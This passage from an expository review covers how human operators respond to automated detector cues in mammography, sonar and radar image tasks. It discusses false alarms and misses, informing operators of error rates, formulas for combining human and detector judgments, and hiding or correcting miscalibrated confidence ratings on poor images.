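Kunar had predicted that people would be better protected against wrong boxes if they judged the image first, as they did in the confirm condition. The false-alarm results did not support this. Wrong boxes raised false alarms in every condition. The size of the increase differed between the confirm and automatic conditions, but the false-alarm rate on images with a wrong box did not differ significantly. Recording an unaided judgment first was therefore not enough to prevent a wrong box from changing the final answer.

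The reduction in misses is also less certain than it looks, because it came mainly from images that contained a cancer but had a box in the wrong place. People answered only yes or no, so someone who mistook the boxed area for a cancer would still score a hit. Kunar acknowledges this and suggests asking people to click on the cancer. Overall d′ did not differ between the conditions, and people took about half a second to give their second answer, too little time for a thorough new search.

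When the box was correct, people missed 11% of cancers in the confirm condition and 6% in the automatic one. Kunar suggests that some people stuck to their first answer and dismissed good advice. Du-Crow and colleagues object that people search less carefully when they know help is coming. In their eye-tracking data, people covered less of an image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow.

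Recording a person's unaided first answer is still useful because it can show whether a false alarm came before or after the detector's advice.

### Telling operators the detector's false-alarm rate

Before they start, operators could also learn how often the detector is wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 70 people looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. A simulated detector drew a rectangle around suspected mines. In one block of images, it gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In another, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. It was 83% accurate in both blocks.

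People who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the detector gave more false alarms. Their threshold fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Those who knew the rates trusted the detector more, and their threshold fell less, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knowing the rates did not affect their d′.

The steadier threshold made almost no practical difference to false alarms. Thresholds above 1 are very strict. With an accuracy of about 82%, they imply false alarms on only about 1% of mine-free images, and a shift of 0.08 would change that rate by a small fraction of a percentage point. The information might matter more in a task like Spain's, where false alarms were common.

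The instructions may also have misled the informed group. The stated false-alarm rate of 12% or 24% "of the trials" was in fact a percentage of the mine-free images, so the detector gave false alarms on only 6% or 12% of all trials. Anyone who took the instructions literally would have trusted the rectangles too little.

The detector did not improve accuracy in either group. On average, people were right on 81% and 82% of the images with it, and on 84% in a later block without it. With the more alarm-prone setting, people's d′ and self-confidence were also significantly lower than in the later block. A single overall false-alarm rate would be even less useful if image quality varied, because an operator would need the rate for images as poor as the one on the screen.

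### Combining separate judgments by formula

People combine advice with their own impressions inefficiently, so a computer could do it for them. The person judges the image without seeing the detector's rating, and the program multiplies the odds from the detector by the strength of evidence in the person's answer:

combined odds = [p / (1 − p)] × L

Here p is the detector's calibrated confidence, and L is the probability that the person gives that answer when the image has a target, divided by the probability when it doesn't. Suppose the detector's confidence is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and the analyst answers no. If the analyst says yes to 69% of images with a target and 31% of images without one, L for a no is 31/69, or 0.45. The combined odds are then 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57%. The program would report a target if both errors were equally bad, but not if a false alarm were twice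 as bad as a miss.

This prevents a red bar from swaying the analyst, but it doesn't correct a wrong rating. If only 40% of the poor images marked 75% contain a target, the true probability after the analyst says no is about 23%. The program would still report a target and usually be wrong. The calculation also requires the analyst's record on images of similar quality, and it assumes the analyst's errors are independent of the detector's.

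Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, tested a different formula. Ten people saw each crowd scene for 0.3 seconds and decided whether a certain face was in it. A neural network classified the same scenes. The formula weighted each person's yes or no by a confidence estimate from recordings of their brain activity. It weighted the network's answer by how far the closest match was from the network's cutoff, then added up the votes.

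Valeriani and Poli report that such groups were up to 35% more accurate than the network, the average participant and unassisted groups of the same size. But only a quarter of the scenes contained the face, so someone who always answered no would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant (72%). Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how the formula affected false alarms.

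Simpler rules show how much the choice of formula matters. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that people and the network make independent errors:

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 23% | 43% |
| Network | 1% | 58% |
| Report the face only if both say yes | 0.3% | 76% |
| Report the face if either says yes | 24% | 25% |

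Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses three quarters of the faces. A formula with good confidence weights could do better by letting the more certain party decide. If the weights are poor, it may do no better than one of these rules.

### Withholding or discounting confidence on poor images

Valeriani and Poli's formula gave the network's vote no weight when the network found no face in the scene. Similarly, when an image is too poor, a display could hide the detector's confidence or show a lower figure. These proposals still need a direct test of their effect on human false alarms, but the smaller radar study by Spain and Bliss allows a rough estimate.

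Hiding calibrated ratings does not help. At the false-alarm rates in that study, 300 noisy images, 100 at each rating, would produce about 80 false alarms with the ratings shown and 86 with them hidden. Hiding the high ratings would prevent some false alarms, but hiding the low ones would cause more. The analyst would also lose the ratings when they are most useful, because a noisy image provides so little information.

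If the ratings are inflated, the result is different. The same study's rates can be applied to the earlier example of 100 poor images marked 75%, of which only 40 contain a target:

| Display | False-alarm rate | False alarms on the 60 empty images |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated rating of 75% | 81% | 49 |
| No rating | 57% | 34 |
| Corrected rating of 40% | about 51% | 31 |

The figure for the corrected rating assumes a straight line between the rates at 25% and 50%. Hiding the inflated rating would prevent about 15 false alarms, and correcting it would prevent a few more. Both would also increase misses, because people would be less willing to say yes to the 40 images with a target. Correcting the rating is better if the developer can recalibrate the detector on similar poor images. Otherwise, hiding it at least avoids showing an unchecked number.

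A warning such as "poor image: confidence may be unreliable" would be easier to add, but its effect is harder to predict. Some operators might ignore the confidence rating, while others might report no target in every doubtful image or become more cautious about missing one. An experiment would have to measure both misses and false alarms on images with and without the warning.

All of these displays also need a way to judge which images are too poor. A general score for blur or noise may not be enough, because the same corruption can affect detectors differently. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it badly damaged some networks' calibration on retinal photographs but had little effect on calibration for chest X-rays. The developer would have to set the cutoff separately for each detector and type of image, based on where the detector's confidence ratings stop matching how often a target is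 present.
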